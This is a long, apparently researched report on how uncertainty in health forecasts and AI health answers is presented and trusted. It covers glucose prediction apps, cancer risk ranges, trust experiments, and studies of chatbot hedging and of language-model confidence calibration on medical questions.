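### Learning how far to trust a forecast

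Fast feedback gives users many more chances to judge a forecast. Suppose 80% of an app's forecasts are close enough for the user's purposes. If she gets one forecast per menstrual cycle, the share that were close enough could easily be anywhere from 54% to 100% after 13 cycles, or about a year. If she gets one for each of three meals a day, the share would usually be between 72% and 88% after a month. To check the meal forecasts, she would need a glucose reading after every meal. A CGM takes these readings automatically, but with finger-prick tests she would have to take each one herself.

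The BeaGL pilot provides the most direct evidence that people use this feedback. Six adults aged 20 to 27 with type 1 diabetes used the app for five months. Early on, some ignored its alerts to see what would happen. One waited 15 minutes each time to see if the alert was accurate, and "started trusting the system" once it was. Another learned that the app used a straight line to predict glucose, and then worked out the predictions by hand. Venugopalan and colleagues had chosen this simple method partly because they thought people would find it easier to understand and trust than a neural network.

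The participants came to trust the forecasts by testing them, as advocates of fast feedback would hope, but the pilot did not measure whether their trust matched the forecasts' accuracy. The person who waited said they then stopped worrying about fluctuations. Even five correct alerts in a row would be compatible with a true accuracy of only 55%, since an app with that accuracy would get five in a row right about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Checking alerts also reveals false alarms but not the lows that the app missed. To discover those, users need to keep an ordinary low-glucose alarm switched on.

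A bigger difficulty is that users can't reliably check a forecast once they act on it. If someone eats a biscuit after a warning and her glucose stays at 80, she can't tell whether the biscuit prevented a low or the warning was wrong. Four of the six participants also had pumps that adjust insulin automatically, which could have prevented a predicted low without their doing anything. GlucOracle's meal forecasts have the same limitation, because a user who swaps her rice for salad never finds out how the rice would have affected her glucose. The only reliable way to check a forecast is to do nothing in response, which can be dangerous when a low is predicted.

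People could also learn to ignore a useful system if it makes frequent errors. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) compared nine forecasting methods in a group of 24 people and recorded about 2.5 to 2.8 false alarms a day for each method. All nine also performed worse after a dose of insulin than at other times, although the estimates were imprecise. Users might therefore learn to trust the forecast at other times and then rely on it too much after taking insulin. To avoid this, they would need to track its accuracy separately in each situation, which would be hard to do from memory.

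People want glucose forecasts. In *It's like a glimpse into the future*, Barth, Bernard and Huang (2024) gave 15 people with type 1 diabetes an app with simulated predictions to use for five days, and interviewed them before and after. According to the University of Zurich's *Blood Glucose Prediction*, participants said they would act on the predictions, but emotions and trust complicated this. A study with simulated predictions can show what people expect to do with a forecast, but not how their trust would change over months of using real forecasts.

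Experience with diabetes may not be enough to prevent misreading. Nine of the 17 patients who misread the screens in the study by Kongdee and colleagues had lived with diabetes for more than ten years, with frequent feedback from their own readings. An app could help users learn by showing each past forecast beside the later reading, as the OvulaRing prototype did for ovulation. It would have to mark the forecasts after which the user ate or took insulin, and count the others separately. Otherwise, every low the user prevented would be recorded as a forecasting error.

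## Point estimates against ranges in personal disease risk

A person with diabetes can check a glucose forecast against the next reading, but someone told she has a 9% risk of colorectal cancer can't check that figure, because it is compatible with her developing the disease or not. She can judge the risk only from how it is presented. Researchers have tested different presentations in randomised experiments, which have the comparison groups that the studies of fertility displays and colour-changing shirts lacked.

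When a period app gives a range of dates, the range expresses uncertainty about an event. In disease risk, a single figure such as 9% already does that. A range of 5% to 13% adds uncertainty about the probability itself, which makes it an *imprecise risk estimate*. This added uncertainty may exist because the model was trained on data from too few people, or from people unlike the user.

### A risk of 9%, or of 5% to 13%

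*Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates* (Han, Klein and colleagues, 2011) reports two online experiments with adults aged 40 and over. In the first, 240 people received a hypothetical estimate of their own colorectal cancer risk. Some saw a single figure and others a range, either in text or as a graphic.

Overall, the range made people more worried about cancer. The effect was stronger in text than in the graphic, and in people who were not optimistic by temperament. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a sharper contrast, in which the range raised both worry and perceived risk in text but lowered both on a bar graph running from 0 to 100%. On such a graph, even the top of the range may look small. But in the second experiment, with 135 people, Han and colleagues added further text and graphics to the displays,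 and the two formats had similar effects.

People who saw the range were not shown a central figure, according to the review, so anxious readers may simply have remembered the upper limit. Others may look at the more hopeful end. Han, Klein and colleagues describe the team's earlier focus groups with 48 adults in *Laypersons' responses to the communication of uncertainty regarding cancer risk estimates*. "Between 5% and 13%" worried most participants more than "9%" did, but it worried some less and left others indifferent. A breast cancer survivor quoted in *Exploring Cancer Survivor Needs and Preferences for Communicating Personalized Cancer Statistics* wanted to see the range around a five-year survival rate of 44%, because a wide range might give a patient hope. She saw less need for a range when the figure was good.

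The extra worry is hard to justify from the numbers. Suppose a woman's true risk is equally likely to be 5%, 9% or 13%. Her overall chance of cancer is (5 + 9 + 13) ÷ 3 = 9%, the same as if the estimate were exact. If she has to decide about screening today, the range gives her no reason to decide differently. However, if she would want a colonoscopy at 13% but not at 5%, the range shows that a test to narrow down her risk could be worth having.

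*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* recommends against showing patients ranges by default. If a patient hears that 30 of 100 people like her will die within five years, she already doesn't know whether she will be one of the 30, and a range around the 30 gives her doctor a second uncertainty to explain. In *Representing randomness in the communication of individualized cancer risk estimates*, Han, Klein and colleagues (2012) tried to better convey the uncertainty about who will be affected. A moving graphic had more effect than the other formats they tested, though the effect depended on how optimistic people were.

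In the 2011 experiments, telling people how their risk compared with other people's had less influence on their perceived risk if they had seen a range. This seems sensible, because if the average risk were 7%, a woman with a 9% risk would be above average, but a woman with a risk of 5% to 13% could be above or below it.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

One argument for showing uncertainty is that people trust exact figures too much. According to *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction*, patients and families may read a probability from an AI tool as a definite answer, and many users defer to such tools because their output looks mathematically precise. The usual worry about showing uncertainty is that people who learn how uncertain a figure is will stop trusting it or whoever published it.

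*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. The experiments used figures about unemployment, migration, tigers and global temperature, not health. In the first, some people read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others were also given a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others were also told that the figure was somewhat uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

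The table combines the four experiments. Each number is the difference from people who saw no uncertainty, in standard deviations (*d*).

| | Figure with a range | Figure with a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain people thought the figure was | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Adding a range slightly reduced trust in the figure and had practically no effect on trust in its source. If the ratings follow bell curves, there is a 54% chance that a random reader of the plain figure would trust it more than a random reader of the figure with a range would, and 50% would mean no effect. The chance is 65% when the plain figure is compared with the verbal statement.

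Readers may have lost more trust after the verbal statement because they had to guess the size of the error. The range ran only 5% either side of the unemployment figure, and "somewhat higher or lower" could easily suggest more than that. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that readers who had assumed a figure was exact can reasonably lose some trust in it. By the same reasoning, readers who imagine too large an error will lose more trust than they should.

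In the third experiment, which compared more formats, a range without a central figure lowered trust in the number, but a range beside a central figure had no significant effect. Han and colleagues' cancer ranges had no central figure, so their results may exaggerate the drawbacks of ranges that include one. The word "estimated" alone had no effect, even on how uncertain people thought the number was. Google's health app uses the same word for its fertile window, and users may overlook it there too.

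Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, in which 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the main figure thought the figure was slightly more uncertain, but trusted it and the statisticians no less. These readers had volunteered for the survey, and they trusted the statisticians a good deal whichever version they saw.

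The best evidence on health figures comes from Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

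Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty *raised* trust in the source, which casts some doubt on the claim that OvulaRing's display of past errors made women trust the company more. Two smaller pieces of evidence are more favourable. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists whose pill-recognition aid showed an uncertainty plot trusted the aid more at the end of the experiment, though their average trust over the whole experiment was not significantly higher. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a randomised trial, staff told surgical patients that AI information might be uncertain and explained who remained responsible for their care. These patients trusted their clinical team more than did patients who had an ordinary supportive conversation. They also felt less uncertain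 about the AI, by 2.5 standard deviations. That difference is remarkably large, perhaps because the questions covered what the conversation had just taught them. Having a person explain an uncertain figure may well increase trust even if showing a range on a screen does not.

### When people don't react to the uncertainty

Kerr and colleagues ran a second study with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, some of whom saw a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day for the coming week. Adding the range, 371 to 1,081, did not reduce trust in the forecast or make it seem more uncertain, although the top of the range was almost three times the bottom. Trust may have been unchanged because readers took no notice of the range. They may also have already assumed that a forecast of deaths was rough, but if they hadn't, the range failed to inform them.

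People also seem to have trouble judging how wide a range is. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, and this made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. Without anything to compare it with, a reader can't easily tell whether 142,000 people is a wide range. A woman who sees her risk given as "5% to 13%" only once would have the same difficulty.

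Recchia, Moser and Freeman (2024), in *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, studied a choice closer to a real medical decision. They asked people to imagine a diagnosis of early kidney cancer and choose between monitoring the tumour and having part of the kidney removed. Participants then saw a page from an online prognosis tool, modelled on a real one for breast cancer, and chose again. In the first of the two main experiments, a third of the 1,777 participants saw a warning that the true benefits might be higher or lower because other factors also mattered. Another third read that the estimates were "less well tested for people with the characteristics you have selected".

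Neither warning changed how much people trusted the tool, its numbers or its algorithm, how confident they were in their choice, or whether they switched treatments. The second warning had no effect on trust even though it gives a patient a good reason to rely on the tool less. People's existing trust in doctors, scientists and health institutions accounted for about 9% of the variation in how trustworthy they found the tool, while the warnings and the logos on the page together accounted for less than 1%. Participants saw the page only once and knew that the case was invented, so a real patient might read the warning more carefully.

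People can adjust their trust to the amount of uncertainty if the display makes it easy to see. Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, showed 161 people maps on subjects such as health, crime and housing. Symbols were sharp where the data were good and increasingly fuzzy where they were poor. People trusted maps with mostly low uncertainty about as much as maps without any fuzziness, and their trust fell as uncertainty rose. They doubted the accuracy of the data more than the honesty of the mapmaker. This is roughly how people should respond, although the experiment measured their ratings, not how they would use the maps.

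Srivastava and colleagues cite a weather experiment that did look at decisions. Joslyn and her co-authors found that people made better decisions about precautions when forecasts gave a range instead of a single value, without any loss of trust. However, weather forecasts are familiar, and people usually know what precaution to take.

### Numeracy

*Numeracy* is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Less numerate people are swayed more by whether a probability is presented as a chance of success or a chance of failure, while more numerate people tend to convert one into the other. A range adds two more numbers to interpret, so it could be most useful to more numerate people, who already need the least help.

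Some evidence suggests that numeracy affects how people respond to uncertainty in risk estimates. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that ranges confused women with less education and lowered their trust, though education is only a rough guide to numeracy. In a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao, Liu and Huang, cited in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, people relied on an AI more appropriately when its uncertainty appeared as a frequency, and familiarity with statistics also affected the quality of their decisions. Han and colleagues tested numeracy as a possible influence in their 2011 experiments, but the personal trait they single out in their conclusions is optimism. People can understand a range such as "5% to 13%" and still be frightened by the higher number.

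Plain words can help people understand how good the evidence is. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* describes parallel randomised trials in Norway and the United States in which people were asked how sure they could be that wearing glasses affected their chance of catching COVID-19. In the United States, a plain-language explanation raised the share of correct answers from 21% to 37%, but nearly two thirds of the people who received it still answered incorrectly. In Norway, 43% of people who got no explanation answered correctly, compared with 47% of those given only a margin of error, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

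Words are less suitable than numbers for conveying the size of a risk. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, 141 Dutch cancer patients and survivors read about the side effects of chemotherapy. They overestimated risks tailored to their age, sex and tumour stage when they read only that a side effect was "common" or "very common", but not when they also read "10 out of 100" or "40 out of 100". A health app could therefore give the risk and its range in numbers and explain in words why the range is wide, for example because the data included few people of the user's age.

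### Confidence and accuracy among hospital staff

Showing uncertainty can also make people less sure of their own decisions. This happened in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, the study in which hospital staff misread the uncertainty bands around forecasts of care demand and absences. The 16 participants, 12 ward managers and 4 nurses, each used three versions of the chart. One showed a single line, one added a band for the 95% prediction interval, and one had both the band and a comparison of last month's forecasts with what happened. They answered questions about the charts and rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7.

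| Version | Confidence (1–7) | Average task score (0–1) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line only | 5.00 | 0.81 | 4.97 |
| Line and band | 3.94 | 0.79 | 4.80 |
| Line, band and past forecasts | 4.44 | 0.80 | 5.00 |

Confidence differed significantly between the versions (F(2, 21.36) = 5.68, p = .011), mainly because it was lower with the band than with the line alone. Trust in the system hardly changed, and neither did the task scores, which reflect how well people read demand and absences from the chart and picked out the days that needed action. People who felt more confident did not score higher.

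Showing past forecasts may have restored some of the lost confidence, but the difference was not significant. Everyone also saw that version last, and one participant reported feeling more confident by the third attempt. Some of the discomfort came from not knowing how to respond. One participant asked, "What do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

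The loss of confidence could be harmful, since a manager who reads the chart correctly but doubts herself may call in extra nurses too late. It could also correct overconfidence. Staffing a month ahead is uncertain, and a manager who was too sure of a single line may now keep someone in reserve. The experiment can't distinguish between these effects because it tested whether people read the chart correctly, not whether their staffing decisions would have worked out. The researchers also drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so nobody could tell how much to doubt the forecasts.

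To tell harm from correction, researchers need to ask people how confident they are in each decision and record whether it was right. Suppose a manager's decisions are right 90% of the time on predictable days and 50% of the time on unpredictable ones, with equal numbers of each. The table shows four ways she might feel about them. The last column is the Brier score, the average squared gap between her confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

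| Her confidence | Predictable days | Unpredictable days | Average | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.23 |
| Lower on every day | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Lower only where it should be | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.17 |
| Too low | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

If seeing a range lowers a nurse scheduler's confidence from 85% to 70% on every day, her average confidence matches her average accuracy, but she still can't tell which days need a reserve. She can tell if the range moves her confidence to 90% on some days and 50% on others. The nurse-scheduling experiment collected a single rating at the end of a session, which can't distinguish these two changes. A range that lowers her confidence to 50% on every day leaves her worse off than her original overconfidence did.

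*Communicating uncertainty can lead to less decision satisfaction* (2011) suggests that women facing cancer treatment may be less satisfied with their decisions after discussing scientific uncertainty, and that this may be a natural result of taking part in the decision. A woman who is less satisfied at the time may still have chosen the treatment that suits her better, and a study would need to follow her for longer to find out.

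*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the measurement that is needed. In the study, 418 people in the United Kingdom judged an AI's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a melanoma score and a score for the assessment's reliability. Participants rated their trust in each assessment and earned a bonus for estimating its quality accurately. Because the true diagnoses were known, the researchers could compare the ratings with the AI's actual performance.

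Ventura and colleagues also varied how they introduced the AI. Only one version reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance. That version warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the result a lot. People did not get steadily better at matching their trust to the AI's performance over 15 cases, but they never received the feedback that a glucose monitor provides. They also struggled to separate their trust in an assessment from how accurate they thought it was, so asking about trust may reveal little beyond how accurate people think the AI is.

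Researchers also need to check whether the uncertainty score is accurate before they blame users for relying on it. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged an AI's labels for blood cell images, with an uncertainty score shown for each label. They agreed with wrong labels in 12 of 30 answers, which the paper treats as overreliance. But half of the wrong labels had low uncertainty scores, so an expert who used the scores as intended would have accepted them.

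## Chatbots that say they are unsure when answering health questions

The experts who judged blood cell images saw an uncertainty score beside each label, but a chatbot can express uncertainty in the answer itself, for example by opening with "I'm not sure, but". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Most of these users lack the medical knowledge to check an answer themselves, so a well-placed hedge could help them a great deal, though a badly placed one could put them off good advice.

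### How a chatbot comes to write "I'm not sure"

The AI behind these chatbots is a large language model, which writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model has to choose between options A, B, C and D on a medical question, and their scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Then:

probability of A = e³ ÷ (e³ + e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 64%

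The model gives A a probability of 64%, B 24%, C 9% and D 3%. A developer could treat the 64% as the model's confidence in A, but it is the chance that the model writes A, which may differ from the chance that A is right. The figure is even harder to interpret in ordinary prose, because the probability is split between different wordings of the same advice, such as "take it with food" and "have it at mealtimes".

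Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe two other approaches. A developer can ask the model the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree, although a model may repeat the same mistake every time. Or the developer can ask the model how confident it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) did this in a separate request after each answer, asking for a whole number between 0 and 100. It concluded that the number was more closely related to how committed the model was to its answer than to whether the answer was correct.

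A simple rule can turn any of these estimates into words, for example by adding "I'm not sure, but" whenever the estimate is below 60%. Chatbots also hedge without such a rule because they imitate human writing. A model can state the wrong dose in an assured, well-formed sentence as easily as the right one.

Training can make chatbots' overconfidence worse. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) says that developers adjust models towards the answers people prefer, and that people prefer answers that sound certain. It also cites research that found models writing in English were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. When models state their confidence as a number, it is often too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88% confidence on average, and their confidence changed too little as questions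 became harder. They got only 59% right on the hardest question set that had no fixed limit on accuracy.

### Random hedges that improved accuracy

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedging in a chatbot's medical answers affects the people who use them. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, recruited 404 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing site and gave them eight difficult yes-or-no questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine but taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Four answers were right and four were wrong.

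One group saw these answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone could search the web, and the AI's answers included links. Asterisks mark significant differences from the group that saw no hedges.

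| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |

First-person hedges made people less likely to agree with the AI and raised their accuracy by nine percentage points. They also made people less willing to use the system, but did not significantly change how much people trusted it to be dependable. Impersonal hedges changed agreement, confidence and accuracy in the same directions as first-person hedges, but not significantly.

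This is limited evidence for first-person wording, because willingness to use the AI was the only measure on which the two hedged groups differed significantly. Kim and colleagues also compared answers with and without a hedge within each group. Impersonal hedges reduced agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while first-person hedges reduced it only from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not significant.

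First-person hedges may instead have made people more careful about every answer. When the AI was wrong but did not hedge, 43.6% of final answers in the first-person group were still correct, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Participants' comments suggest that people in the first-person group may have checked more because they thought the AI itself was limited. In that group, 20.7% blamed the hedging on the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where more people blamed a hard question or conflicting sources.

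Many people still accepted the AI's wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Only 52.0% of final answers were correct in these cases, while people without the AI got 64.7% of the same questions right, mostly by searching the web.

### Where the hedges need to go

Surprisingly, random hedges helped even though they gave no clue to which answers were wrong. They probably prompted people to check the answers, which was worthwhile because the AI was wrong half the time. Checking would be less useful with a more accurate chatbot.

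Suppose a chatbot answers 100 health questions, gets 80 right, and hedges on 20. The table compares hedges placed at random with hedges placed mostly on the wrong answers. The last column shows the results if the user looks up every hedged question and finds the right answer 74% of the time, as people without AI did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

| Hedges | On right answers | On errors | Appropriate reliance if she sets aside hedged answers | Right answers if she looks them up |
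|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 at random | 16 | 4 | 68 | 79 |
| 20 mostly on errors | 4 | 16 | 92 | 91 |

Suppose a chatbot hedges on 20 answers and a user sets them all aside. If the hedges fall at random and she loses 16 right answers to avoid four wrong ones, she would do better to ignore the hedges. If the hedges fall mostly on wrong answers, she could instead avoid 16 wrong answers and lose only four right ones.

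Randomly placed hedges don't help a user choose which answers to check, even if she is very afraid of mistakes. If a wrong answer would be so harmful that a 20% chance of error is too high, she should check all 100 answers, because those without a hedge are just as likely to be wrong. Random hedges can only remind her that the chatbot makes mistakes, and a general warning could do that without singling out good answers.

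The results from Kim and colleagues suggest the same for a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. An impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right, and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. If the chatbot hedged 100 answers at random, 80 of them right, people would lose about nine correct final answers and gain about three. With first-person hedges, they would lose about 2.4 and gain about 1.7, so the effects would almost cancel out. These estimates are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions.

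A chatbot that gets 80% of its answers right would be calibrated if it stated 80% confidence in every one, but users would not know which answers to check. Its stated confidence also needs to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. UC Irvine (2025) calls the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones the "discrimination gap". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which the UC Irvine article describes, found that people generally overestimate how accurate models are, but that adjusted explanations can help them judge an answer's uncertainty.

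### Can a model find its own errors?

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, asked five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had them state their confidence in each answer. The last column, calculated from the published error rates, shows the share of each model's wrong answers that would carry a hedge if one were added whenever stated confidence was below about 80%.

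| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | Errors the rule would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 16% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75% | 91% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 99% | 1% |

GPT-5, the newest of the five, was close to calibrated, and the rule would catch four fifths of its errors. Tahermazandarani and colleagues don't report how many right answers the rule would also hedge, but with an average confidence of 81%, there could be many. For the other models, the rule would be nearly useless. The two at the bottom of the table are small models that anyone can download, and companies have since released much stronger models than any of the five.

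Tahermazandarani and colleagues also warned the models that the questions might be missing some clinical details. The models' confidence barely changed, which the researchers see as a failure. But the questions were otherwise the same and accuracy hardly changed either, so there was no reason for a calibrated model's confidence to fall.

A harder test replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. The test is somewhat unfair, because the question still contained all its information and only the right answer was missing. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%. LLaMA-3's stated confidence averaged 97%, although the probability calculated from its token scores was only 28%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

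*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested openly available models on questions about medical images. The models were more overconfident when they had to answer in their own words than when they chose from a set of options, which real users rarely provide. Larger models were no better in this respect.

A developer can correct overconfidence by comparing stated confidence with past results. If answers stated with 90% confidence have been right 70% of the time, the chatbot can show 70% instead. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of correction for AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. The agents' stated confidence was too high to read as a probability, but it was still useful for ranking, which matters most when deciding where to hedge.

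### Bars, percentages and highlighted words

Villavicencio and colleagues tested a model's own uncertainty estimates on 192 people who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four. The first group saw no uncertainty estimates. The second saw a percentage and a red bar for the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning. The fourth saw the answer with the words the model had been least likely to choose shaded red.

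None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% with the single bar to 65.7% with no uncertainty information. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, possibly because readers took the unshaded words as confirmed. The diagram of reasoning steps led people to click on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and to do fewer web searches. The bar and the diagram also made people less confident in their own answers.

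The displays may have failed because the uncertainty estimates were poor. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select questions for accurate estimates, because they wanted to reproduce what current methods give users. When a model is overconfident, a short red bar appears beside a wrong answer, which could reassure the reader. By contrast, none of the random hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues presented an answer as 90% certain.

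A much larger experiment found that people react only slightly to stated confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong version of the medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some answers were labelled as high or low confidence, some gave a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, and some included a phrase such as "not all the sources I checked agree".

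Participants rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale, giving those marked as high-confidence an average of 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. If they had taken a confidence of 30% literally, they would have rated the answer as probably wrong. They trusted medical answers less than non-medical ones regardless of how confidence was displayed. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer significantly affected their trust.

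People disagree about what "85% confident" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Users like her would check less because of a figure the designer meant as a caution.

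Interviewees said that a confident error would bother them much more than a correct answer marked as doubtful. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots should err towards low confidence. That may protect trust in the product, but it also means hedging more correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

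Participants in the screenshot experiment had no decision to make, which may explain why the displays had so little effect. None of these experiments studied patients asking about their own symptoms. Someone with chest pain might take a chatbot's statement that it is unsure far more seriously, or might notice only the reassuring parts of its answer.

### Hedges that people don't notice

How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact words that introduce it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the 40-point gap between "pretty" and "quite" is unlikely to be chance. A developer who programs a chatbot to say "pretty sure"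 for 80% confidence can't assume that users will understand it that way.

People may not notice milder hedges at all. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to rate 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain, rashes and fever in a child. Accurate answers averaged 5.3 out of 7 for sounding confident when written in a tentative tone and 5.4 when written in a confident one. Inaccurate answers averaged 4.1 in a tentative tone and 4.0 in a confident one. People seem to have rated answers as confident when they believed them, regardless of the wording.

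Some of the "tentative" answers were hardly hedged, though. A reader with a headache and disturbed vision was told "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", where "probably" did little to weaken the reassurance. This advice was wrong, but 36% of participants thought it was accurate. Denecke and Gabarron also used an AI to write the answers, judged their accuracy without a clinician and showed them to everyone in the same order, so the survey can't isolate the effect of tone.

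### What health assistants tell their users

Popular chatbots commonly show a short standing warning such as "AI can make mistakes", according to Zhou, Tu and colleagues. In the example of 100 answers, this warning applies to all of them, so it can't help anyone pick out the 20 errors. Medical disclaimers are less consistent. Denecke and Gabarron cite studies that found them in about 70–100% of chatbot answers about health, but also research showing that many commercial chatbots have dropped them. The studies may have covered different products or dates.

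Less is known about hedges within individual answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that "I'm not sure" was the most common hedge in text from chat models, and it is one of the phrases that led people to reject almost every answer. None of the studies described here measured how often assistants available in late 2026 hedge on medical questions, or whether they hedge mainly when they are wrong.

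Medical disclaimers had no consistent effect in the survey by Denecke and Gabarron. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 88% for answers without one. The 89% was for an answer claiming that heartburn is never dangerous. Most participants recognised this advice as wrong, so the disclaimer may have had nothing to do with their caution.

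To test whether a fuller warning works better, Zhou, Tu and colleagues randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. Some cards focused on health, and some explained how the risks arise. The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. But people became no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Those who knew more about AI did gain confidence, while those who least enjoy analytical thinking lost some. The experiment did not test whether anyone's decisions improved.

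For urgent symptoms, an instruction may be more useful than any statement of uncertainty. One answer in Denecke and Gabarron's survey warned that chest pain "could be a heart attack" and told the user to call emergency services immediately. Like a red day in Natural Cycles, the instruction protects users without requiring them to judge the probability themselves.

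## AI companions that interpret wearable data

Several companies now offer assistants that use a language model to turn sleep, heart-rate and activity data into written answers to questions such as why a user slept badly on Tuesday. The user can't check the answer against a medical reference, as she could with advice on treating heartburn, and her watch recorded only part of what happened that day.

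### From a number to a reason

*A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes Insights explorer, a Fitbit assistant that participants tried. The system first identified the period, measurements and calculation needed to answer a question, such as average sleep over the past month. It flagged unusual values, such as a high resting heart rate, by comparing them with the user's personal range. A language model then explained the results.

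Suppose a woman averages 9,000 steps a day, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and walks 6,500 on Tuesday. Her watch can count steps fairly well, so the model can report that Tuesday was 1.25 standard deviations below her average. But to write "you walked less because you were stressed", the model would need a measurement of stress and some reason to rule out rain, a deadline or a watch left on the charger, and it may have neither.

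A day with few steps may have no particular cause. If a user's daily step counts follow a bell curve, about 16% of days, or roughly one a week, will be at least one standard deviation below average. A companion that gave a reason for each of them would offer almost 60 explanations a year, many of them for ordinary variation.

### An audit of 14,922 explanations

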